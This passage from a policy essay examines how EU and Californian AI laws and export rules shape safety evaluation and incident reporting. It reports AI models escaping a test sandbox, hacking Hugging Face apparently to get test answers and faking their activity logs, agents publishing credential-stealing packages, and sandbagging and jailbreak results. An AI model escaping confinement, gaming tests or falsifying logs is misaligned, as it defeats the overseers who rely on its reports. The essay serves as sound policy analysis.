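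Exemptions for published work make sense because a government can do little to control something that anyone can download. But they are awkward for safety researchers, who often want to share a dangerous model or result with a few trusted people without publishing it. Suppose an American laboratory wanted a team in India to study why one of its closed models deceives users. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the laboratory would generally have needed a licence to send that team the weights, but not to publish them. It could instead have let the team use the model over the internet, but then the team could not have examined the model's internal workings directly.

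The same problem can arise with research results. A scientist who agrees to keep part of a study secret for national-security reasons may lose the exclusion for fundamental research, and may then need a licence to discuss that part with foreign colleagues. This gives researchers a reason to publish everything or to work only with people who don't need a licence. The law probably has less influence on whether companies publish weights, since most companies that keep them secret do so for commercial reasons and would lose far more by publishing than they saved on licences.

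China proposed a similar exemption in October 2026. Its draft export controls cover 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They would apply to deploying a restricted model overseas but not to letting foreigners use it through a website, app or programming interface. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and the commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

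The Chinese exemption appears narrower than the American one. It covers what is already public, while new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. If that means a developer needs permission before releasing the weights of a restricted model, publishing would no longer be a way around the controls. Foreign safety researchers could still query the model through an online service, but those who need the weights would have to wait until the developer got a licence. Meanwhile, they could still study DeepSeek-V3, because its weights are already public.

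## Do legal lists of risks decide what evaluators measure?

A compute cutoff determines which developers must test their models, but not what they must test for. In the EU, most of the detail on what to test for is in a code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter lists four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The European Commission's spending on evaluations follows that list closely. It is much harder to show that the list changed what laboratories test, because they had already named most of those risks.

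### What the Code requires

The Commission appointed independent experts to draft the Code and published it in July 2025, after nine months of work. In a statement included in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. A company that doesn't sign the Code must still meet the Act's requirements and show in some other way that it does.

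Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk includes making it significantly easier for malicious people to develop these kinds of weapons. Loss of control means humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

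Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, but they can drop any that don't meet the Act's definition of systemic risk. They can't do this with the four listed risks, which include biological weapons. Suppose a company is deciding whether to assess its model for discrimination. It must consider the possibility, because the Code gives non-discrimination as an example. But the Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Small models discriminate too, so the company could conclude that discrimination doesn't meet the definition and decide not to assess it.

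For each of the four listed risks, the company has to define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It then runs evaluations to find out which levels the model has reached. Its testers must try at least as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as a real attacker would. They must also guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. They need access to a version with as few safeguards as possible, and the Code considers at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations. Some of the testing must be open-ended, so that testers might notice behaviour they weren't looking for.

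Qualified outside evaluators must test the model as well, unless the company searches for them and fails to appoint any, or the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe. After release, the company generally has to give independent evaluators free access, including to a version with minimal safeguards, and may not retaliate against those who follow its rules. It can normally delay their publications by no more than 30 working days. Outside researchers could gain a lot from this, but the access is tied to the systemic risks the company has identified, so somebody studying discrimination may have no claim to it.

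### How discrimination left the mandatory list

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed five mandatory risks. Four were close to those in the final version, and the fifth was "large-scale, illegal discrimination". The draft's example was a model whose biases pass into many products, or into automated systems that make important decisions about large numbers of people.

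The third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice, dated 11 March 2025 (BEUC, *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice*, 2025), moved discrimination to an optional list of risks. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital-rights group CDT, explains that the drafters thought the optional risks were better handled under other laws, including the AI Act's own rules for AI systems and the EU's data-protection law. The drafters also appeared to read the Act's definition of systemic risk narrowly.

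CDT objected that the other laws leave gaps, since the maker of a hiring tool can do little about a bias in the underlying model. It also argued that some discrimination does increase with capability, citing research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were also more prejudiced against people who used it. If that finding holds for current models, discrimination at least partly meets even the narrow reading of the Act.

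A third reason for the change bears on whether laws follow the practices of AI laboratories. The drafters wanted to make compliance as easy as possible by adopting an approach that "many companies are already using", according to CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter from more than a dozen organisations and academics. They cited the safety frameworks of nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The letter's signatories replied that only one of the nine seriously addressed human rights and child sexual abuse material.

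Some critics wanted a different list. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a set of comments on the third draft, repeated objections to the chosen risks that the company had raised months earlier, and favoured focusing on more immediate concerns. The final Code kept the four risks. It strengthened the position of discrimination slightly, because companies must now draw on the list of examples when they look for further risks, but they can still decide not to test for discrimination.

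### California's definition

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the amount of harm and by its cause. A frontier model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
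- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes information that people could get in much the same form without an AI model. A company applying the definition to biological weapons therefore needs to know how much its model adds to what a determined person could find online. Researchers call this "uplift" and measure it by giving one group a model and another only the internet.

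California's wording on cyberattacks is narrower than the Code's. A criminal gang that directs a model through each stage of an attack provides human oversight, so the attack does not seem to fit the second cause. The Code would cover such an attack if it were large and sophisticated enough. California also has no category for manipulation, so a model that swung an election would not count. A model that defrauded people of more than $1 billion on its own could count, because the law includes theft by false pretence.

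| Risk | Second EU draft | Final EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Mandatory | Mandatory | Covered |
| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory | Covered if it causes mass harm |
| Cyber offence | Mandatory | Mandatory | Covered if the model acts without human oversight |
| Manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Only through crimes such as fraud |
| Discrimination | Mandatory | An example to consider | Not covered |

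Of the two laws, California's also prescribes less, because it lets large developers choose the tests behind the assessments they publish. The harm thresholds are little help in choosing those tests, because nobody can measure in a laboratory whether a model will injure 49 people or 51.

### Nine million euros of evaluations

The clearest case of a list shaping research is a contract for technical help with enforcing the Act, which the Commission's AI Office opened to bids in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gives the budget as €9.08 million. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, divides the work into six lots. The first four cover CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The fifth covers "sociotechnical risks", and the sixth is for software to test models that act as agents.

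Contractors on the first five lots hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how each kind of harm could happen and what level of capability should cause concern. They then build new evaluations, fit existing public ones into the same scheme and write a standard procedure for reporting results. The office can also ask them for larger studies, such as measurements of uplift. The office had settled on these lots by May 2025, while the Code was still in draft, so it started planning research around the legal list before the list was final.

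FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) reports that the first lot went to a group led by FAR.AI, a non-profit that does safety research. The group includes SecureBio and SaferAI. FAR.AI has a three-year plan of work and will also do red-teaming for the manipulation lot. The fifth lot went to a group led by the consultancy Technopolis, which includes Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that studies bias in algorithms. That group's work runs to the end of 2028, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026).

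The Commission is therefore paying for evaluations of every risk on the mandatory list, and it would be surprising if these contractors produced the same work without the money. But it is also paying for research outside the list, so being left off didn't exclude a subject from funding. The sums are modest. If the Commission split the budget evenly among the lots and over three years, each would receive

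€9.08 million / (6 × 3) ≈ €504,000

a year, enough for a small team.

Some of the contractors were already doing this work. SecureBio (2026) describes the European award as its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commission's money may have expanded an existing field more than it created a new one. The new evaluations will be private to the Commission, which makes it harder for developers to train models to pass them but also prevents other researchers from building on them.

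### Turning the Act into benchmarks

Academics began to use the Act's terms before the Code existed. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) translated the law into tests for language models. They collected requirements from all the relevant parts of the Act, including those for high-risk systems, and grouped them under six principles, such as privacy, transparency and fairness. Where they could, they made each requirement measurable, then looked for existing benchmarks to test it. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), a later review, counts about 27 benchmarks in the suite.

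Some of the Act's requirements were hard to turn into measurements. For example, the Act requires "appropriate" explainability but doesn't specify how much is enough, and researchers had no suitable tool for measuring how explainable a language model is. Guldimann and colleagues reported such gaps in the hope that other researchers would fill them.

The researchers ran the suite on 12 models, and none fully met the requirements. Smaller models generally did badly on robustness and safety, and almost all the models had trouble with diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. The researchers blamed a disproportionate focus on capabilities. They expected the Act to make developers pay more attention to neglected subjects and to lead to better benchmarks for them.

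Nine months later, the Code made a different set of subjects mandatory for the largest developers. COMPL-AI tests fairness and privacy because Guldimann and colleagues started from the Act's general principles, whereas the Code's drafters started from the definition of systemic risk and left both subjects to the developer's judgement. Researchers trying to follow the Act can therefore end up with very different tests, depending on which part they start from.

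In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) asked how well popular benchmarks cover the risks in the Code. They reviewed the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies used. They left out tests of coding and mathematics, kept five others and added a recent one, Humanity's Last Exam. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions.

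A language model then sorted the questions into categories the Code uses to describe sources of risk. Thirteen are capabilities, such as evading human oversight, and nine are "propensities", or tendencies, such as discriminatory bias. To check the model's sorting, Prandi and colleagues had human experts label a sample of 597 questions.

On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question in the collection tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or do AI research on its own. Those capabilities are central to loss of control, one of the four risks the Code requires providers to assess.

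The zeros are less alarming than they look because all six benchmarks consist of questions with known answers, which can't show whether a model will copy itself to another computer. Laboratories and their contractors test for this by giving a model tools and a task in a controlled environment, but Prandi and colleagues did not include such tests. The six benchmarks also don't include SecureBio's biological evaluations, which Prandi and colleagues' own review found that OpenAI and Anthropic had used.

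The percentages also call for caution. The two largest categories leave only 7.2% for the other twenty, yet 30% of the questions come from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. Unless the categories overlap or the model discarded much of BBQ as irrelevant, it must have classified most of those questions as something other than discrimination.

These results don't show how the Code affected research, because researchers wrote the benchmarks before it was final and for other purposes. The study is most useful as a baseline. If somebody repeated it in 2028 with the benchmarks popular then, and also counted tests of agents, a large rise in the loss-of-control categories would be consistent with an effect of the law. But the rise could equally be due to models having become much better at acting on their own.

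### A compute cutoff for peer review

One proposal would bring legal definitions into scientific publishing. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, should demand more evidence from papers that call an advanced model safe. They complain that the most consequential claims are often the hardest to check, because companies publish a conclusion and withhold the test.

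Under their proposal, a claim can come within scope if the model exceeds the EU's cutoff of 10^25 operations or California's 10^26. California's cutoff has no effect here, because any model above it is also above the EU's. A claim can also come within scope at any level of compute if the paper reports an evaluation of CBRN uplift, autonomous cyber offence, self-replication or strategic deception. The researchers added this rule so that nobody could avoid coverage by training a small but dangerous model.

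Authors would have to list each safety claim and the material needed to check it. Normally they would publish that material. If publishing it were dangerous, they could show it to a confidential panel instead. If they could do neither, they could mention the claim but not use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release.

The proposal shows how a legal category could affect academics who have no duties under either law. If a university group tested a small model for CBRN uplift and found none, its paper would face the extra requirements, while a paper on the same model's racial bias would not. Some groups might switch to subjects with fewer requirements, although good evidence on dangerous capabilities would also become more credible. The proposal comes from a position paper, which I wouldn't treat as evidence of what conferences do now.

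### Did the laws copy the laboratories?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, focused on catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons, and on models that act autonomously against their designers' wishes. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, which tracked cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research.

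OpenAI's four categories are nearly the same as the Code's four and were published a year and a half earlier. The Code probably drew on them, since its drafters cited OpenAI's framework. The second draft also listed the considerations used to choose risks, including "established practice", meaning that developers, scientists or others had already shown how to assess some part of the risk. The drafters were therefore less likely to require assessment of a risk that nobody had learned to test, so existing research shaped the law almost by design.

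Companies may also have influenced the drafting more directly. An investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, found that large technology companies had privileged access through special workshops for model developers. The Commission said that everyone had an equal opportunity to take part, and Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered developers. The published drafts are better evidence of industry influence than either side's account, because in them the drafters cite existing company practice as a reason for their choices.

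But the companies developed their lists in contact with governments. In July 2023, before any of these frameworks appeared, seven companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI promised the White House that they would test models for biological, chemical and cyber risks and for the ability to copy themselves. They also promised to examine societal risks such as bias and discrimination, which their later frameworks mostly left out. Laboratories, officials and outside researchers had been discussing the same dangers for years, so each could have taken the categories from the others.

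Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt that attention narrowed because of legal lists. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria from established risk management. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and concentrated on familiar categories such as CBRN and cyber offence. The companies had written these frameworks voluntarily, mostly before the Code was final.

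The Code requires a structured search for further risks and open-ended testing, which is more than the companies had promised. If companies now do more of either, the law is a more likely cause than it is for CBRN tests, which they were already running. But outsiders can see a new benchmark much more easily than they can see whether a company has looked hard for unexpected risks.

### The case of manipulation

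Manipulation is a better test than the other three risks because the laboratories disagreed about it while the drafters were writing the Code. If companies simply follow legal lists, they should have started or continued to track manipulation as this became mandatory. But the drafters should have dropped it when a leading laboratory did if they were simply following companies.

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories in its Preparedness Framework. Under its new criteria for those categories, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm had to be either sudden or impossible to undo. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through other measures, including its rules for how models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into influence operations.

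The third draft of the Code, with manipulation on the mandatory list, was then five weeks old, and OpenAI presumably knew what was in it. The draft did not stop OpenAI from removing the category from its framework. The Commission still included manipulation in the final Code, which it published on 10 July, and OpenAI announced the next day that it intended to sign.

On 22 September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. The new category covers models that could cause severe harm by systematically and substantially changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google had already signed the Code, so the timing is consistent with the law having influenced the change, but Google DeepMind said the change built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people.

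That research predates the Code. In March 2024, Google DeepMind researchers published evaluations of dangerous capabilities, including tests of persuasion and deception with human participants. The law therefore can't have prompted the company to start studying the subject, though it may have persuaded the company to make it a formal category with a threshold and planned safeguards.

It is hard to tell what OpenAI has done since. As a signatory, it has to assess its systemic-risk models for harmful manipulation, whatever its own framework tracks. But under the Code, companies send their detailed reports to the AI Office and need to publish only summaries, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risk, so OpenAI could be running thorough tests that outsiders never see. In October 2025 it did announce that it would add emotional reliance on ChatGPT to its standard safety tests. This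 is related to manipulation, but OpenAI presented it as part of its work on users' mental health, not as a response to the Code.

Neither simple explanation fits the manipulation case. One company dropped the category even though a coming law was moving towards requiring it. Another adopted it just after the law required it, but says it did so for its own reasons. Two companies are also a very small sample. A comparison within one company might tell us more, because the Code requires signatories to assess manipulation and SB 53 mostly doesn't. If a company evaluated manipulation under the Code but left it out of its Californian framework, the law would be the obvious explanation.

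### One condition in OpenAI's framework

California lets large frontier developers choose much of the list of risks themselves, but they must publish a safety framework and follow it. Stelling and colleagues note that each violation can cost up to $1 million, though they consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation.

The first public dispute came in February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, the first of its models that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused the company of breaking its own framework. The group said that a high rating required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not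 appear to have put these in place.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework was ambiguous, but said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex. It had tested the model for autonomy, and its experts had judged that the model did not have enough to require the safeguards. The company said it was confident it had complied with the law.

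Critics rejected both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. It added that any ambiguity in the wording was something OpenAI ought to have settled before the model came out.

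OpenAI's interpretation is at least coherent, because a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to undermine the people supervising it. The critics have the stronger argument on timing. A published framework is useful mainly because it commits a company before the company knows which answer will be convenient, and a clarification released with the model comes too late to do that. California's attorney general would not say whether the office was investigating.

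Nolan's report does not address whether that provision covers GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI has not published the model's training compute. If it is below California's cutoff, the company may have had no duty under the provision to apply its framework to this model, although the law's ban on misleading statements could still matter.

The dispute made measuring autonomy legally important. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies while it worked on better methods. A better test would help it show whether the safeguards were required. But it could also avoid another dispute by rewriting the condition for requiring them. SB 53 allows a company to change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

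## What goes unstudied because it falls outside the definitions?

Researchers neglect some subjects because the work is expensive, because nobody profits from it or because only companies have the data. If a legal definition is the cause, the neglect should begin around the time the law appeared, and systems inside the definition should get more study than similar ones outside it. Four subjects may be neglected because of legal definitions: incidents before a model's release, specialised biological models, small or modified models, and harms in ordinary use.

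### Incidents before release

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the models to an isolated computing environment. They escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models had carried it out. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had put on sale on 9 July. A research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

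OpenAI apparently had no duty to tell California about any of this. The state requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to its Office of Emergency Services, but Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. New York and Illinois define these incidents in the same words, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

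The definition has four categories, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) set out in its analysis of the bill.

| Category of critical safety incident | Did the Hugging Face break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this causes death or bodily injury | No, there were no known injuries |
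| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No, the harm was far below 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury | No, there were no known injuries |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Unclear |

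The fourth category is the only one that doesn't require actual harm, but an incident must meet all of its conditions. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, they could not tell whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence of deception has since become stronger. Mission Local reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found that the models had faked parts of their own activity logs.

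The exception for tests in California's AI law probably doesn't apply to OpenAI's evaluation, because it covers only tests designed to provoke deception and OpenAI was testing hacking ability. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported, however, that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation.

The remaining condition is about catastrophic risk, and Arnold and Llerena consider it the hardest to meet. The incident must have demonstrated a materially greater risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. A developer could reasonably say it didn't, even though a model that breaks out and attacks a company on its own seems more dangerous than one that can't.

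### The incident definition or the compute cutoff?

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic gave a different explanation in December, saying the break-in escaped regulation because of the 10^26 compute threshold. Snow did not specify which threshold he meant.

McCandlish could be right that the models were below the cutoff, but nothing public confirms it. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, and McCandlish can't see its figures. The Institute for Law & AI says in its recommendations to California that public data doesn't show whether the internal model was above or below 10^26.

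The incident definition largely explains why the break-in was not reportable. The first three categories would have excluded it however much compute OpenAI had used, because the required harm didn't happen. The compute cutoff could have mattered only under the fourth category, and only if the incident met the condition about catastrophic risk. Lowering the cutoff to 10^25 operations would probably not have made the break-in reportable. Removing the harm requirements could have made it reportable only if at least one of the models was trained with more than 10^26 operations.

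Legislators added or enlarged both obstacles late in the process. According to the committee's analysis, amendments to the bill limited some categories to incidents that result in harm and removed foundation models below the compute cutoff. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry.

### How much did the missing duty matter?

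Outsiders have learned a lot about the Hugging Face break-in without a mandatory report. OpenAI published a long technical account in August and let two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. But OpenAI controlled what the non-profits could examine. Mission Local reports that they could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded.

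A report under California's law would not have filled those gaps. The developer only has to give the date of the incident, describe it briefly, explain why it counts as a critical safety incident and state whether the company was using the model internally. The public will see only combined, anonymous information, published once a year. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and say California still has to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

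The definition probably matters more for finding out how often such incidents happen. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins soon after OpenAI did, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) notes that none of the break-ins triggered the law. Other developers may have had incidents they didn't disclose. Researchers can use a detailed account of one break-in to learn how it happened, but they can't estimate a rate when companies choose which cases to disclose.

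European experience gives some support for this. The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report "serious incidents", but its definition was written for finished AI systems and focuses on death, damage to infrastructure or property, and violations of fundamental rights. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office. According to Herbosch, OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Herbosch suggests that the unclear definition may be part of the reason. Another plausible reason is that Hugging Face had already made its own break-in public, so OpenAI had less to lose by reporting it.

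GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement made the Hugging Face case easier to bring under European law, because that model was on the market by the time Hugging Face's systems were compromised. Herbosch warns that an incident involving only internal models might go unreported. Developers often keep their most capable models internal for months, so the unreported incidents could include those that safety researchers would learn most from.

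California requires large frontier developers to send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law doesn't prescribe how thorough the assessments should be, and the Institute for Law & AI points out that a company can limit what the state learns by assessing less.

Research in this area is also thin because of cost. OpenAI said that better security for training and testing had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*), but it has still asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. The academic study of AI incident reporting is also young. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no comprehensive analysis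 of which reporting designs suit which circumstances, and counted only China and the EU as requiring reporting for general-purpose AI in July 2025.

Investigators can sometimes get information that falls outside a reporting duty. California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. A subpoena can cover much more than a four-line incident report, but it usually follows an incident that is already public.

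### Specialised biological models

Some AI models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They can predict a protein's shape or propose a new protein, which is useful for developing drugs but might also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report on a model trained mainly on biological sequences if its training used more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general cutoff.

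That cutoff disappeared with the order in January 2025. A month later the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, and its partners released Evo 2, a model of DNA with 40 billion parameters. They trained it on about 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, so

C ≈ 6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24

which is 22 times the old biological cutoff but only about a forty-fifth of California's. Europe's rules for general-purpose models don't cover it easily either, because it doesn't generate language, images or video.

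Epoch AI examined about 370 biological models in a survey published in early 2025 and found that only 3% had any safeguards. One common safeguard is to leave the sequences of dangerous viruses out of the training data. Later that year RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*. They identified more than 1,100 tools and assessed 57 of the most advanced. They put 13 in the group of greatest concern, and 8 of those were fully open, so anyone could download and change them.

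Epoch AI's 3% figure measures precautions, not research. A developer might study a model, conclude that it is harmless and add no safeguards. That conclusion would be fair for many of these tools, since RAND Europe and its partner put 44 of the 57 they assessed outside the group of greatest concern. The eight open tools are more worrying, because users can easily remove safeguards from a model they have downloaded, and developers would find it hard to add them later.

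The loss of the legal cutoff can't explain Epoch AI's result. The survey describes a field that developed before the executive order or during the nearly 15 months it was in force. The order required companies to report, not to add safeguards, and universities and non-profits built many of the models. Most biological models were also too small to be covered. Epoch AI estimates that AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind model that transformed protein structure prediction, took about 3 × 10^21 operations to train, a thirtieth of the biological cutoff.

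A better explanation is that the people who build these tools are mostly biologists with small budgets and a strong habit of publishing everything. Testing for misuse takes specialist knowledge, secure facilities and sometimes information that is dangerous to share. A company selling a chatbot can pay for this out of revenue, but a university laboratory usually needs a grant.

Some researchers have done safety work on Evo 2 without a legal duty to do so, and without needing a regulator to classify the model first. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data, then checked that the model performed poorly on them. Black and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, found that further training could partly undo the effect of this exclusion.

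No American law appears to have replaced the biological cutoff directly. The government has instead focused on companies that make DNA to order, since a design on a computer is harmless until someone produces it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise the rules for screening these orders, and in July his AI Action Plan proposed requiring institutions with federal research funding to buy from suppliers that screen. Screening has an advantage over a compute cutoff because a supplier can check a sequence without knowing which model designed it.

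The change of policy also makes research on suppliers' screening software more valuable. In a paper published in *Science* in October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues tested whether this software could recognise dangerous proteins that AI tools had redesigned. Some programs missed many of them. After the researchers and suppliers improved the software, it caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The study began in 2023, before the policy changed, so the change didn't prompt it.

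Sandbrink argued in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) that language models could help people with little training attempt an attack, while specialised tools mainly increase what experts could achieve. If the larger danger comes from the many people who currently lack the skills, it is reasonable for evaluators to concentrate on general-purpose models, starting with chatbots. The distinction is becoming less useful, though, because a language model can now run specialised software for a user. Testing the language model alone would miss part of what the two can do together.

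### Small, modified and open-weight models

Models below the compute cutoffs are, if anything, the most studied in academic safety research. Few universities can train a large model or examine the internal workings of a closed one, but researchers can download a small open-weight model, retrain it on a few chips and publish everything they did.

The UK AI Security Institute has helped to study such models too. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at the institute, the non-profit EleutherAI and elsewhere trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing text about biological threats from the training data. They then tried to teach the missing knowledge back. The best-protected models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this retraining on 300 million tokens. With about 550 billion training tokens, each model took roughly

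6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (5.5 × 10^11) ≈ 2.3 × 10^22

operations, less than a four-hundredth of the EU's cutoff for systemic risk. The method would be most useful for open models, whose users can remove safeguards added after training.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues used an even smaller model in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They studied why training a model on narrowly harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. They reproduced the effect in a model with half a billion parameters, which a good laptop can run.

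These studies use small models to answer general questions, and they don't show whether a particular model that people download is safe. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, many of them modified versions of others, which is far too many for anyone to check. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) found 8,608 repositories of language models modified to weaken or remove their safety training. He tested 20 of the modified models on requests such as those for election disinformation and criminal instructions. They complied with 80% on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Size made little difference, and some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as models five times larger.

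The European and Californian definitions leave out nearly all models whose safety training has been removed, because removing it takes very little compute. Including them would probably not produce much research. People who remove a model's refusals on purpose already know what the change does and are unlikely to write a careful risk assessment. Many are hobbyists who post under pseudonyms. A regulator would get more from testing a sample itself, as Sokhansanj did, than from imposing a duty on every uploader.

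The definitions could matter more for companies that release capable models just below a cutoff. Such a company has staff, money and a reputation to protect, so a duty to test might well change what it does. DeepSeek-V3 was released without published dangerous-capability tests, but xAI published none for the much larger Grok 3 either, so DeepSeek's example doesn't show whether the definitions made a difference.

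Government institutes can also test models that fall outside the legal definitions. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models. When evaluators used a common jailbreaking method, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. R1-0528 is a descendant of V3, and no American compute cutoff covers it. The center chose DeepSeek because its models were popular and Chinese. An institute that is free to choose which models it tests can respond to public concern or national rivalry instead of following a legal category, although it might then overlook an equally vulnerable model from a friendly country.

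### Harms in ordinary use

An AI model can harm people even when nobody misuses it and it works roughly as its developer intended. It may give bad medical advice, invent a legal case, treat job applicants unfairly or encourage a lonely user to depend on it. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes nearly all such harms, and the EU's code of practice leaves most of them to the developer's judgement.

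*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) measured how much attention companies and universities give to these subjects. Of the 9,439 papers on generative AI it collected from January 2020 to March 2025, 1,178, about one in eight, were about safety and reliability. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities with strong AI research. The researchers sorted the papers by subject and compared the companies with the universities.

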